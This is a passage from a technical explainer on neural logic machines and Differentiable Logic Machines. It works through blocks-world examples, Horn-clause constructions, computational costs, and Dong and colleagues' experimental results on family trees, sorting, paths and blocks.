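3. *Permutation* adds a copy of each predicate for every order of its arguments. On(x, y) gains the copy On(y, x), whose matrix is the transpose of the original. A predicate of arity 3 has six orders.
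4. *A multilayer perceptron* takes all the values that now belong to one pair of objects and computes new valuations for that pair. The same perceptron, with the same weights, handles every pair. In the units for other arities, it handles single objects, triples and so on.

Two equations express these steps:

Iᵢ⁽ʳ⁾ = Concat(Expand(Oᵢ₋₁⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾), Oᵢ₋₁⁽ʳ⁾, Reduce(Oᵢ₋₁⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾))

Oᵢ⁽ʳ⁾ = σ(MLP(Permute(Iᵢ⁽ʳ⁾); θᵢ⁽ʳ⁾))

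The symbols have these meanings:

- i is the number of the layer, from 1 to D, and r is the arity of the unit.
- Oᵢ⁽ʳ⁾ is the set of arity-r predicates that layer i outputs. O₀ holds the input facts and O_D holds the conclusions.
- Iᵢ⁽ʳ⁾ is the collection of predicates that the unit assembles before it computes anything new.
- Concat places predicates side by side without changing them.
- θᵢ⁽ʳ⁾ is the set of weights in the unit's perceptron.
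- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The unit for arity 0 has nothing to expand, and the unit for arity B has nothing to reduce, so each omits the corresponding term.

*Sparse and Local Networks for Hypergraph Reasoning* (Xiao, Kaelbling and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a single layer with the rule Son(x, y) ← Male(x) ∧ Parent(y, x). Expansion turns the property Male into a relation, and permutation adds a copy of each relation with its arguments reversed. The perceptron then receives four values for each pair: Male(x), Male(y), Parent(x, y) and Parent(y, x). To compute Son(x, y), it only has to combine Male(x) and Parent(y, x).

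Each layer of an NLM corresponds roughly to one round of forward chaining. ∂ILP applies the same program in every round, whereas each NLM layer has its own weights and can apply different rules. When the network controls an agent, a small additional network scores the action Move(x, y) for each pair (x, y) in the last layer, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

### Logic from sigmoid neurons

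The perceptrons can have hidden layers, but Dong and colleagues used none in their experiments, so each new predicate is the output of a single neuron. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies the sigmoid function. With suitable weights, it can compute the basic logical connectives.

| Connective | Neuron | Output when true | Output when false |
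|---|---|---|---|
| not v | σ(5 − 10v) | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| u and v | σ(10u + 10v − 15) | 0.993 | at most 0.007 |
| u or v | σ(10u + 10v − 5) | at least 0.993 | 0.007 |
| u and not v | σ(10u − 10v − 5) | 0.993 | at most 0.007 |

In the neuron for "and", one true input contributes 10, which is not enough to offset the bias of −15. Two true inputs contribute 20, so the output is σ(20 − 15) = σ(5) = 0.993. Doubling all the weights and biases would bring the outputs within 0.0001 of 0 or 1.

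A single neuron can't compute "exactly one of u and v". Its output either always rises or always falls as a given input increases, but in this case making the second input true has to reverse the effect of the first. If the MLPs inside an NLM have no hidden layers, the NLM needs two layers, one to compute "u and not v" and "v and not u", and another to join them with "or".

Before the NLM, Towell and Shavlik had already treated such neurons as rules in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*. They translated hand-written Horn clauses into a network, with a unit for each conclusion, and then refined the weights on examples. Their rules had to be propositional, with no variables, because the training algorithms of the time couldn't handle variables. An NLM gets the effect of a variable by applying the same neuron to every object, or to every pair of objects.

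### Clear and Moveable in two layers

The following network derives Clear and Moveable for the blocks scene. Its weights are a hand-made example, not the result of training.

For relations in layer 1, permuting the arguments of On(x, y) gives On(y, x). A "not" neuron then computes NotUnder(x, y) = σ(5 − 10·On(y, x)), which is close to 1 when y is not on x.

| x | y = a | y = b | y = c | y = floor | Minimum of the row |
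|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| b | 0.007 | – | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| c | 0.993 | 0.993 | – | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| floor | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 | – | 0.007 |

For the properties in layer 1, a neuron copies IsGround because the next layer also uses it: Ground(x) = σ(10·IsGround(x) − 5). The copy is 0.007 for each of the three blocks and 0.993 for the floor.

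In layer 2, the unit for properties performs a reduction by taking the minimum of each row of NotUnder. The result, in the last column of the table, means "for every y, y is not on x", which is the definition of Clear(x).

*Layer 2, perceptron.* A neuron for "and not" computes Moveable(x) = σ(10·Clear(x) − 10·Ground(x) − 5).

| x | Clear(x) | Ground(x) | Moveable(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.992 |
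| b | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| c | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.992 |
| floor | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.000 |

The transposed copy of On is necessary because reduction always removes the last argument. In On(x, y), the last argument is the object underneath, so taking the maximum over it tests whether x rests on something. The result is 1 for blocks a, b and c and 0 for the floor. Clear depends on whether anything rests on x, so the object on top has to be the last argument, as it is in the transposed copy.

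A unit reduces predicates before it permutes them, so layer 1 has to swap the arguments before layer 2 can reduce the result. Dong and colleagues mention Clear as a possible output of the first layer, but this would require an input relation that already lists the lower object first.

A third layer can derive the valid moves. Layer 2 computes Moveable and also Placeable(x) = σ(10·Clear(x) + 10·Ground(x) − 5). In layer 3, expansion and permutation make Moveable(x) and Placeable(y) available for every pair, and an "and" neuron combines them into ValidMove(x, y). Its valuation is 0.992 for the four moves that forward chaining by hand produces, and at most 0.007 for the other eight pairs.

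Copying a fact from layer to layer works well only if the weights are large. With a weight of 10, a copied valuation stays at about 0.993 through any number of layers. With a weight of 4 and a bias of −2, a true fact falls from 1 to 0.88, then 0.82, then 0.78, and continues towards 0.5. In some of their networks, Dong and colleagues avoid this problem with residual connections, which pass on a layer's inputs unchanged alongside its outputs, so the original facts reach every layer directly.

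### Scenes of any size

Suppose a fourth block, d, sits on c. The matrix for On grows to five rows and five columns, and the neuron for NotUnder now runs on 20 pairs instead of 12. NotUnder(c, d) is 0.007, so the minimum of c's row falls to 0.007 and c is no longer clear. The weights stay the same, just as a lifted rule does when the number of objects grows.

The number of weights depends only on how many predicates each unit takes in and outputs. One example is a middle layer of a network with breadth 3 and eight predicates of each arity, the number Dong and colleagues used.

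| Unit | Predicates collected | Orders of the arguments | Inputs to each neuron | Weights and biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arity 0 | 8 + 16 = 24 | 1 | 24 | 200 |
| Arity 1 | 8 + 8 + 16 = 32 | 1 | 32 | 264 |
| Arity 2 | 8 + 8 + 16 = 32 | 2 | 64 | 520 |
| Arity 3 | 8 + 8 = 16 | 6 | 96 | 776 |

The 16s from reduction include each predicate twice, once for the maximum and once for the minimum. The layer has 1,760 parameters whether the scene contains five objects or 500. An ordinary perceptron with one input for every possible On atom would need new weights for each extra block.

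Maximum and minimum also help on larger scenes because their results stay between 0 and 1 regardless of the number of objects. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Expressiveness and Generalization of Hypergraph Neural Networks* that a sum would grow with the number of objects. This growth could push the values of later neurons far outside the range that occurred in training.

A network that runs on a larger scene may still give wrong answers there. If no tower in training was taller than two blocks, a network could learn that any block resting on another block is clear. This rule is lifted and runs on scenes of any size, but it is false for the middle block of a tower of three. Sharing weights rules out solutions that depend on particular objects or a fixed number of them, but not general rules that are true only in small scenes.

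### Building a Horn clause

Dong and colleagues prove that an NLM can reproduce Horn clauses, provided that it has enough layers, breadth and predicates. Their proof divides the variables of a clause into three groups: those that appear only in the head, only in the body, or in both. In blocks-world terms, their example is

R(x, z, w) ← On(x, y) ∧ On(y, z).

The body is true when x rests on some y that rests on z. The variable y appears only in the body, and w only in the head. The proof has to cover clauses with head-only variables like w, even though a programmer would have no reason to include one. The construction has four steps.

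1. *Expand.* The two body atoms concern different pairs of objects. Expansion gives each a third argument, so that both become predicates over x, y and z.
2. *Combine.* Permutation lines up the arguments, and an "and" neuron computes Both(x, z, y), which is true if x is on y and y is on z. The variable y comes last so that reduction can remove it.
3. *Reduce.* The maximum over y gives Some(x, z), which is true if at least one suitable y exists.
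4. *Expand.* Another expansion adds w, and the result is R(x, z, w).

The blocks scene has 24 ordered triples of different objects. Both is true for only one of them, with x = a, z = floor and y = b. After reduction, Some is true only for the pair (a, floor). Expanding and combining take one layer here, reducing takes a second and adding w takes a third. The network needs breadth 3, even though On and Some have arity 2, because the rule relates three objects at once.

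Longer bodies don't make the construction much harder, since one neuron can join any number of conditions with "and". But a body atom that lacks several of the clause's variables needs several expansions, each in its own layer. In an ordinary Horn clause, y may be the same object as x or z, but the NLM's tables leave out such cases. A clause that relies on them needs extra versions that use properties like p′(x) = p(x, x). The example is unaffected because blocks never rest on themselves.

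### From one clause to a program

Dong and colleagues then extend the proof to a set of clauses. If no predicate depends on itself, directly or through others, the clauses can be ordered so that each uses only input facts and predicates defined earlier. For the blocks world, one such order is Clear, Moveable, Placeable, ValidMove. They build a small NLM for each clause and stack these NLMs in that order. They first give different names to clauses that define the same predicate, and use a further NLM to join those clauses' results with "or".

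This stack performs forward chaining because each network adds conclusions that later networks use as facts. It is deeper than necessary, since an actual NLM can derive several predicates in one layer, as the example does with Moveable and Placeable.

The condition that no predicate depends on itself excludes recursive clauses such as Above(x, y) ← On(x, z) ∧ Above(z, y). A network with a fixed number of layers can apply this clause only a fixed number of times. Each application takes two layers, one to handle x, y and z together and one to remove z. The predicate On already gives the pairs that are one step apart, so a tower of ten blocks needs nine applications, or 18 layers, to derive that the top block is above the floor.

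A different rule needs fewer layers. If x is above z and z is above y, then x is above y. Each application of this rule doubles the distance the network can cover, so four applications, in eight layers, cover 16 steps, which is enough for the tower of ten. Dong and colleagues' network for deciding whether a path of at most four edges connects two points has four layers, which is the number doubling requires, while adding one edge at a time would take six.

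Even with doubling, a network of a given depth cannot handle towers above some height. Having separate weights in each layer also makes training harder, because the network has to learn the same recursive rule again for every application. Luo and colleagues present a theory relating an NLM's depth and breadth to the problems it can solve. They also describe a version that reuses the same weights in all layers, so it can run for more layers on larger inputs.

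Breadth sets another limit. One of Dong and colleagues' tasks is to find the points in a graph that have exactly two outgoing edges. The rule they give for it is

TwoOut(a) ← ∃b ∃c ∀d (Edge(a, b) ∧ Edge(a, c) ∧ ¬Edge(a, d)),

where a, b, c and d are all different. It says that a has edges to b and c and to nothing else. The rule compares four objects at once, and the network for this task had breadth 4.

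The arguments of a predicate also have to be variables or existing objects, not function symbols. A function symbol would let a rule refer to "the successor of x" and so create new numbers without end. The NLM's tables have one row for each object in the input, so they can't represent new objects. For a task about numbers, the input has to list the numbers in advance and include Succ(x, y) as a relation between them.

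### What the proof says about learning

The proof shows that suitable weights exist for any program within these limits, but not that gradient descent will find them from a random start. Dong and colleagues report that only 40% of their training runs on the blocks world reached a perfect score. The proof also assumes as many predicates as the program requires, whereas their networks computed eight predicates of each arity per layer.

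The proof also doesn't imply that a successful network contains a short program. An NLM's weights can take any values, and most settings don't match a simple combination of "and", "or" and "not". The network could pass every test with neurons that each compute a weighted combination of dozens of facts. Dong and colleagues use small perceptrons partly to encourage simple rules, but this limits only the number of neurons, so each one can still use many facts.

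### The cost of considering three objects at once

One pass through the network takes time of order

O(m^B · D · C²),

where m is the number of objects, B the breadth, D the depth and C the largest number of predicates that any unit outputs. The notation means that the time grows at most in proportion to this product. There are about m^B combinations of objects for the largest arity. For each combination, in each of the D layers, the perceptron computes up to C outputs from a number of inputs that is proportional to C. The number of weights is of order D · C², without m.

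The number of combinations rises quickly with the arity.

| Objects | Ordered pairs | Ordered triples | Ordered sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 720 | 5,040 |
| 50 | 2,450 | 117,600 | 5,527,200 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 970,200 | 94,109,400 |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 997,002,000 | about 994 billion |

With 50 objects, eight predicates of arity 3 have 940,800 valuations in each layer. The perceptron's inputs take more space than these outputs because each triple has 96 inputs, which makes about 11.3 million numbers, or 45 megabytes at four bytes each. Computing the outputs takes about 90 million multiplications, compared with 1.3 million for the relations between pairs. Training has to store the values from every layer to compute the gradients, so its memory use also grows with depth.

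The NLM scales much better than ∂ILP with the number of predicates. Doubling C roughly quadruples the NLM's computation, whereas Dong and colleagues describe ∂ILP's computation as exponential in the number of predicates. This makes it more practical for the NLM to use the many intermediate concepts that a blocks-world policy needs. Higher arities still require a lot of computation in both systems. They add combinations of objects, and the number of argument orders grows from six for arity 3 to 24 for arity 4 and 120 for arity 5.

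Dong and colleagues expect the NLM to be practical only for fewer than about 1,000 objects. Xiao and colleagues write that networks of this kind can barely handle graphs with more than 100 points. Most of the stored valuations are zeros, since few relations hold between randomly chosen objects. Xiao and colleagues therefore store only the entries that matter and train on small parts of the graph, which allowed them to use graphs with more than 10,000 points.

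### What a person can read

We can understand some things about a trained NLM without studying its weights, because its inputs and outputs have names and its wiring has a fixed logical meaning. A number in the unit for arity 1 describes a property of one object, and a maximum over the last argument means "there exists". Depth and breadth limit how far the network can reason. For example, a network of breadth 2 has no predicate that relates three objects.

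The shared weights also guarantee that two blocks the input doesn't distinguish get the same valuations, as lifted rules do. The guarantee applies only when the input contains no arbitrary labels. In Dong and colleagues' blocks world, the input includes comparisons between the blocks' identification numbers, so the network could learn to prefer blocks with low numbers.

The learned rules themselves are much harder to find. In the hand-made example, a reader can recognise "and not" because the neuron has only two non-zero weights. A trained neuron for relations may have 64, and after the first layer most of its inputs are unnamed predicates that other neurons computed. Different weights can also encode the same rule. The example negates On in layer 1 and takes the minimum in layer 2, but a network could reach the same conclusions by copying On(y, x), taking the maximum and negating the result.

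*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) shows how to translate neurons into rules. If every input is close to 0 or 1, a neuron is true whenever the weights of its true inputs add up to more than a threshold. A program can therefore search for sets of inputs that are sufficient to make the neuron true. For a neuron with three inputs, each with a weight of 4, and a bias of −6 (a threshold of 6), it finds that any two inputs are enough, which gives three rules. The number of possible subsets doubles with each added input, from eight for three inputs to about 18 billion billion for 64.

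Towell and Shavlik made the task manageable by grouping similar weights and looking for rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions hold". The extracted rules could still disagree with the network, mainly because they omit many small weights that can add up to a large effect. Their networks were also easier to interpret than an NLM, which starts from random weights and has no labels for its units. They built theirs from hand-written rules, so each unit had a label from the start, and its meaning usually changed little during training. The search also assumes that intermediate valuations are close to 0 or 1, which may not hold in an NLM because it is trained to produce correct final answers, with no such requirement on the intermediate values.

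Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the rules an NLM learns are implicit in its weights, and they leave extracting readable rules to future work. They also say that, unlike in traditional ILP, one cannot establish the network's accuracy by inspecting its rules. Instead, they tested one trained blocks-world network on 100,000 random problems, found no failures, and calculated with 99.7% confidence that its accuracy is at least 99.98%. That figure applies to problems from the same random generator. A readable rule would also let a reader work out what the agent does in arrangements that the generator rarely or never produces.

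## Neural logic machines tested on family trees, sorting, paths and blocks

In 2019, Dong and colleagues tested the NLM on ten tasks with labelled answers and three in which an agent learned from reward. For each task, they trained the network on small scenes and tested it on scenes four or five times as large. The best networks scored 100% on all thirteen tasks. However, they were given a lot of help during training, and most training runs failed on two of the tasks.

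### Family trees and graphs

In the family tasks, the input lists each person's sons, daughters, father and mother. The network has to derive five other predicates, such as HasSister(x) and IsMGUncle(x, y), meaning that y is an uncle of x's mother. In the graph tasks, the objects are coloured points, some of them joined by edges. The network has to decide, for example, whether a path of at most six edges connects two points.

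Training used families of 20 people and graphs of 10 points. The tests also included families of 100 and graphs of 50, and each accuracy figure is based on 1,000 random cases. Dong and colleagues compared the NLM with ∂ILP and with a memory network, which stores facts as separate entries and answers a question by searching them several times.

The NLM scored 100% on every task at both sizes. So did ∂ILP, except on the task of finding points with exactly two outgoing edges. That task needs an invented predicate of arity 3, and ∂ILP ran out of memory on it. The table shows the memory network's accuracy when true and false cases count equally, and the number of NLM training runs that succeeded.

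| Task | Memory network, training size | Memory network, larger size | Successful NLM runs out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a father | 99.9% | 65.2% | 10 |
| Has a sister | 85.5% | 66.4% | 10 |
| Grandparent | 84.7% | 63.7% | 10 |
| Uncle | 85.8% | 64.0% | 9 |
| Maternal great uncle | 98.4% | 81.7% | 2 |
| Next to a red point | 94.6% | 91.9% | 9 |
| Path of at most 4 edges | 90.5% | 88.0% | 10 |
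| Path of at most 6 edges | 58.8% | 67.9% | 6 |
| Exactly 1 outgoing edge | 99.7% | 81.2% | 10 |
| Exactly 2 outgoing edges | 61.8% | 87.7% | 10 |

Counting true and false cases equally matters because most pairs of people are not related in a given way, such as grandchild and grandparent. A network that always output "no" would be right about most pairs but would score only 50% on this measure. For grandparents in families of 100, the memory network classified 97.7% of all pairs correctly but scored only 63.7% when true and false cases counted equally.

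The memory network probably did worse on large families because it had far more entries to search. A family of 20 has 380 ordered pairs of people, and a family of 100 has 9,900. The NLM and ∂ILP apply the same computation to every pair, so extra people don't make any single judgement harder. In these results, the NLM has little advantage over ∂ILP in accuracy.

The maternal great uncle relation was difficult to learn because small random families contain few maternal great uncles, so the network had few positive examples. When Dong and colleagues allowed up to 30 people in the training families, five of ten runs succeeded instead of two. Ten runs are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

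In another test of the NLM, each point in a graph carried an image of a handwritten digit, and the task was to find the points next to a 0. An image classifier and an NLM, trained together on graphs of 10 points, reached 99.4% accuracy on graphs of 50.

### Sorting and path finding

In the three reward tasks, the agent received a reward of 1 for finishing within a step limit and lost 0.01 for every move. The table shows the share of problems each agent completed and its average number of moves on those problems.

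| Task | Size | Memory network | NLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 10 numbers | 100%, 22 moves | 100%, 8 moves |
| Sorting | 50 numbers | 90%, 986.6 moves | 100%, 45 moves |
| Path | 10 points | 45%, 13.3 moves | 100%, 4 moves |
| Path | 50 points | 12%, 42.7 moves | 100%, 4 moves |
| Blocks world | 10 blocks | 0% | 100%, 12 moves |
| Blocks world | 50 blocks | 0% | 100%, 84 moves |

In Sorting, the objects are the positions in a list, and each action swaps the numbers at two positions. For every pair of positions, the input contains their order in the list and how their numbers compare. This is enough to sort any list with one rule, which swaps x and y if x comes before y and holds the larger number. Dong and colleagues call such a policy trivial, but sorting with few swaps is harder.

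Sorting a random list of n numbers takes at least n − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) swaps on average, which is 7.1 for 10 numbers and 45.5 for 50. The NLM's 45 moves are therefore about as few as possible. On their project page, Dong and colleagues describe the NLM's method as very similar to selection sort, which repeatedly puts the smallest remaining number in its place. In other runs, the NLM learned methods that resembled bubble sort, which swaps neighbours and would take about 612 swaps for 50 numbers.

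In Path, the agent starts at one point of a graph and chooses which point to visit next until it reaches a target. During training, the target was one to five edges away, and the step limit equalled the length of the shortest path, so one wrong move meant failure. In the tests, the target was always four edges away, and the NLM found a shortest path every time.

The test graphs were larger than the training graphs, but the paths were not longer. The network's depth limits how far it can trace connections, so these results don't show that the agent could find a target ten edges away.

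### Matching one blocks world to another

The blocks world in these experiments has two scenes, an operating world and a target world, with the same numbered blocks. The agent moves blocks in the operating world until it matches the target, and it receives a reward of 1 only when every block is in place.

With m blocks, there are 2m + 2 objects, because each of the two worlds has m blocks and a ground. Four numbers describe each object: its world, its identification number and its horizontal and vertical position. The network receives only comparisons of these numbers, such as whether x is to the left of y, at the same horizontal position or to the right. The input doesn't include On or Clear. The comparisons give 12 relations for each ordered pair of objects. A problem with 50 blocks has 102 objects, 10,302 pairs and 123,624 input facts, and the agent chooses among 2,550 actions.

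The memory network never finished within its limit of four moves per block. The NLM always did, but its plans were not especially short. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, describe a simple plan that always works, which is to put all the blocks on the table and then build the target towers from the bottom up. This takes at most two moves per block, or 20 moves for 10 blocks and 100 for 50. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for all large problems.

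We can estimate how many moves the simple plan would take on the test problems. Dong and colleagues' program creates each world by placing blocks one at a time on the ground or on an existing tower, choosing at random, which produces an average of 3.9 towers for 10 blocks and about 9.4 for 50. The bottom block of each starting tower is already on the ground, and the bottom block of each target tower can stay there, so the simple plan needs about 2 × (10 − 3.9) = 12 moves for 10 blocks and 2 × (50 − 9.4) = 81 for 50. The NLM took 12 and 84, so it did no better than the simple plan and may have learned something close to it.

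### Help during training

The network needed the ready-made comparisons to handle larger scenes. The relation "x is to the left of y" means the same thing in a world of any size. If the network received raw positions instead, a 50-block world would include numbers that never appeared in training. Jiang and Luo's multilayer perceptron failed on larger grids for this reason. With the comparisons supplied, the network also doesn't have to learn how numbers are ordered, which is a large part of the Sorting task.

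Training in the blocks world followed a curriculum that began with two blocks and added one per lesson, up to twelve, because rewards are rare when there are many blocks. An agent that moves at random soon reaches the target with two blocks, which have only three possible arrangements, but it would almost never get a reward with twelve, which have about 12.5 billion.

The agent had to pass an exam on new problems from its three most recent lessons before moving to the next one. The pass mark rose by half a percentage point per lesson, from 95% to 100%. Dong and colleagues also sorted the exam problems into those the agent had solved and those it had failed. In the blocks world, they drew 60% of the training problems from the solved group and 40% from the failed group, so that the agent could practise what it got wrong without losing earlier skills.

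Besides learning from reward, the blocks-world agent was trained with an auxiliary loss to predict whether a move was valid or what effect it would have. This loss had a weight of 0.1 in the total, and it gave the agent feedback on its moves even when it never reached the target. To predict whether a move is valid, the network has to work out which blocks are clear, which is information the policy also needs. Dong and colleagues write that the NLM can learn the blocks world from a reward that indicates only whether the agent has finished, but in this experiment it was also trained on labels for the validity or effects of its moves.

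They also built the final action layer by hand. For each block, it joins the properties computed in the operating world with those computed in the target world, so the network doesn't have to learn that both sets describe the same block. A further layer then scores Move(x, y) from the properties of x and y.

This design restricts how the agent can choose moves. Suppose block a is ready to go onto b, and c is ready to go onto d. If the network computes only "ready to move" and "ready to receive a block", then moving a onto d gets the same score as moving a onto b. To avoid this, the network has to single out one of the two intended moves first, perhaps by comparing positions or identification numbers. The final layer also makes the policy harder to read because it consists of ordinary weights.

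Dong and colleagues say that training NLMs requires techniques such as the curriculum, but they didn't test the agent with each technique removed. The experiments therefore show what the combination can do, but not how much the NLM's design contributed.

### How often training succeeded

For each task, Dong and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed. An agent succeeded if it scored 100% on the final exam. In the labelled tasks, a run succeeded if its training loss fell below a threshold, usually 0.000001.

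| Task | Layers | Breadth | Training episodes, at most | Successful seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 3 | 2 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Path | 5 | 3 | 24,000 | 60% |
| Blocks world | 7 | 2 | 50,000 | 40% |

The perfect test scores apply only to networks from successful training runs. Someone who wants one working agent can use the exam to identify failed runs, so the main drawback is the extra training. If 40% of runs succeed, five runs have a 92% chance of producing at least one success. For maternal great uncles, where 20% of runs succeed, reaching the same chance takes about 11 runs. These figures are rough because four successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate of about 12% to 74%.

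Unreliable training is a bigger problem for someone who wants to understand the agent. Successful runs can learn different methods, as they did in Sorting, so findings about one network may not apply to the next.

### The rule for ShouldMove

To show how much logic the blocks world requires, Dong and colleagues wrote rules for one part of the decision, whether a block should move. By their definition, a block should move if it can be moved and at least one block below it doesn't match the target. This definition takes nine steps.

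1. IsGround(x) ← ∀y Above(y, x)
2. SameXAbove(x, y) ← SameWorldID(x, y) ∧ SameX(x, y) ∧ Above(x, y)
3. Clear(x) ← ∀y ¬SameXAbove(y, x)
4. Moveable(x) ← Clear(x) ∧ ¬IsGround(x)
5. InitialWorld(x) ← ∀y ¬SmallerWorldID(y, x)
6. Match(x, y) ← ¬SameWorldID(x, y) ∧ SameID(x, y) ∧ SameX(x, y) ∧ SameY(x, y)
7. Matched(x) ← ∃y Match(x, y)
8. HaveUnmatchedBelow(x) ← ∃y (SameXAbove(x, y) ∧ ¬Matched(y))
9. ShouldMove(x) ← InitialWorld(x) ∧ Moveable(x) ∧ HaveUnmatchedBelow(x)

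Steps 1 to 4 find the blocks with nothing on top. SameXAbove means x is somewhere above y in the same tower. Step 5 selects the objects in the operating world, which has the lower world number. Steps 6 and 7 check whether an object is in the same position as its copy in the target world. Step 8 checks for a misplaced object further down the tower, and step 9 combines the conditions.

An NLM of breadth 2 could compute these rules in four layers. The first would compare pairs of objects to find SameXAbove and Match, and the second would use reduction to get Clear and Matched. The third would find each pair in which x is above an unmatched y, and the fourth would remove y to produce ShouldMove. The trained network had seven layers, which left three for deciding where the block should go.

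The printed rules contain two mistakes. Step 1 requires every other object to be above the ground, but the other world's ground is at the same height, so no object satisfies it. This doesn't affect ShouldMove, because step 8 already excludes the ground, which has nothing below it.

The other, more serious mistake is that the rules never check whether x itself is in the right place. Suppose a is on b, and the target has both blocks on the ground. Block b is already in position, so a has no unmatched block below it and ShouldMove(a) is false. ShouldMove(b) is also false because b isn't clear. An agent that followed the rules would stop without reaching the target.

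Zimmer and colleagues give a complete hand-written policy that avoids this mistake. A clear block needs to move unless it and everything below it are already in position. If such a block can go directly to its final position, the agent moves it there. If none can, the agent puts one on the ground. Gupta and Nau prove that a strategy of this kind never takes more than twice as many moves as the shortest plan.

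The full policy has 23 rules. One defines "y is between x and z", a relation among three objects that the policy needs to tell whether one block is directly above another. An NLM of breadth 2 can't represent this relation, so Dong and colleagues' agent must have solved the task without that definition.

### Estimating accuracy without rules

A reader can find the mistake in ShouldMove by hand with two blocks, but Dong and colleagues had to rely on random tests to check the NLM. A network that fails on a fraction p of problems has a (1 − p)ᴺ chance of passing N random tests in a row. If it fails on one problem in 500, it would pass all of the usual 1,000 tests about 14% of the time, so those tests couldn't rule out occasional failures.

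Their blocks-world test on 100,000 problems is much stronger evidence. A network that failed once in 17,000 problems would have a 0.3% chance of passing it. Accuracy is therefore at least 99.994% at the same 99.7% confidence, slightly higher than the 99.98% that Dong and colleagues derived from a looser formula. The result applies only to the network they tested, and a network from another training run would need its own test.

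Some arrangements also rarely come up in random tests. The blocks form a single tower only if each new block lands on the existing tower instead of the ground, which has a probability of one half each time. This happens in one world out of 512 with 10 blocks, and about one in 560 trillion with 50 blocks, so 100,000 random 50-block problems would almost certainly not include a single tower of all 50.

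## Logical computation units in Differentiable Logic Machines

A neural logic machine (NLM) can't be written out as rules because each of its neurons adds up dozens of weighted predicates. Zimmer and colleagues' Differentiable Logic Machine (DLM) keeps the NLM's layers and wiring but replaces the neurons with logic modules. Each module selects a few predicates, usually two, and joins them with a soft "and" or a soft "or". After training, the selected predicates form a logic program that a person can read and a computer can run without the original network.

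### Inside a logic module

Like an NLM, a DLM has one computation unit for each arity in every layer, and it expands, reduces and permutes predicates before it computes new ones. In Zimmer and colleagues' experiments, each unit outputs eight new predicates, half from "and" modules and half from "or" modules.

A module has a slot for each condition in its rule. Each slot has a weight for every predicate it could select, and the weights in a slot add up to 1. With two slots, the module first computes two weighted averages,

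Q = Σ w_P · P and Q′ = Σ w′_P · P,

where P is the table of valuations for one predicate and the sums run over all the available predicates. It then joins the averages entry by entry:

- soft AND: Q · Q′
- soft OR: Q + Q′ − Q · Q′

These are the product formulas from the table of soft connectives. If one weight in each slot is 1 and the others are 0, the module computes the ordinary "and" or "or" of two predicates.

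The weights come from a softmax over trainable parameters θ:

w_P = exp(θ_P / τ) / Σ exp(θ_R / τ),

where R runs over all the predicates available to the slot. The number τ is the temperature, and lowering it moves more weight to the predicate with the largest parameter. If two predicates have parameters of 1 and 0, the leader's weight is 0.73 at a temperature of 1, 0.88 at 0.5 and 0.99995 at 0.1.

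Like Dong and colleagues, Zimmer and colleagues treat valuations as probabilities. Multiplying probabilities is correct only for independent events, and predicates about the same blocks are rarely independent. Zimmer and colleagues consider this error harmless because the final program uses only true and false.

### Negation and preservation

A negation operation also prepares the inputs by supplying 1 − P for every predicate P. In half of the modules, one of the two slots can select only negated predicates, and the other modules use no negation. A unit with eight outputs therefore has two modules each for "P and R", "not P and R", "P or R", and "not P or R". Zimmer and colleagues point out that this restriction doesn't reduce what a sufficiently large network can express.

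Preservation adds a constant predicate to each slot's options, True in an "and" module and False in an "or" module. Since "P and True" and "P or False" both equal P, a module can use the constant to pass a predicate to the next layer unchanged. A neuron in an NLM can only approximate this copy.

Both operations are useful for deriving Top(x), meaning that nothing is on x, from On:

- Under(x, y) ← On(y, x) ∧ True
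- Top(x) ← ¬∃y Under(x, y) ∧ True

The first rule swaps the arguments, and the second negates the result of a reduction. Computing Top takes two layers, as Clear does in an NLM, although Zimmer and colleagues describe Top as computed in a single layer.

With enough layers and breadth, a DLM can express any program of Horn clauses with negated conditions, as long as it has no function symbols. Some concepts need more layers than in an NLM, because a module is simpler than a neuron. A single neuron can test whether at least two of A, B and C are true. With two-slot modules, the same test takes three layers:

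1. Compute "A and B" and "A or B", and copy C.
2. Compute "C and (A or B)", and copy "A and B".
3. Join the two results with "or".

The extra layers make each step readable.

### BlockNotTop before and after selection

In Zimmer and colleagues' example, block a is on block b, and blocks b and c are on the floor. The module has to find blocks with something on top of them. Only b qualifies, because the floor is not a block. The input predicates are Top and On. Reducing On gives two more properties, OnSome(x), meaning "x is on something", and OnAll(x), meaning "x is on everything".

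| x | Top(x) | OnSome(x) | OnAll(x) | BlockNotTop(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| floor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct rule is BlockNotTop(x) ← ¬Top(x) ∧ OnSome(x). An "and" module with one negated slot can represent it. The candidates for the negated slot are ¬Top, ¬OnSome, ¬OnAll and True, and those for the other slot are Top, OnSome, OnAll and True, so each slot has four weights.

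Suppose all the parameters start at 0, which makes every weight 0.25. For block b, the negated slot gives 0.25 × (1 + 0 + 1 + 1) = 0.75 and the other slot gives 0.25 × (0 + 1 + 0 + 1) = 0.5, so the module's output is 0.375. If training then raises the parameters of ¬Top and OnSome to 2, their weights rise to 0.71 at a temperature of 1, and to 0.95 at a temperature of 0.5. The table shows the module's output at each stage.

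| x | Equal weights | Parameters of 2, temperature 1 | Parameters of 2, temperature 0.5 | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.375 | 0.174 | 0.034 | 0 |
| b | 0.375 | 0.730 | 0.949 | 1 |
| c | 0.375 | 0.174 | 0.034 | 0 |
| floor | 0.250 | 0.096 | 0.017 | 0 |

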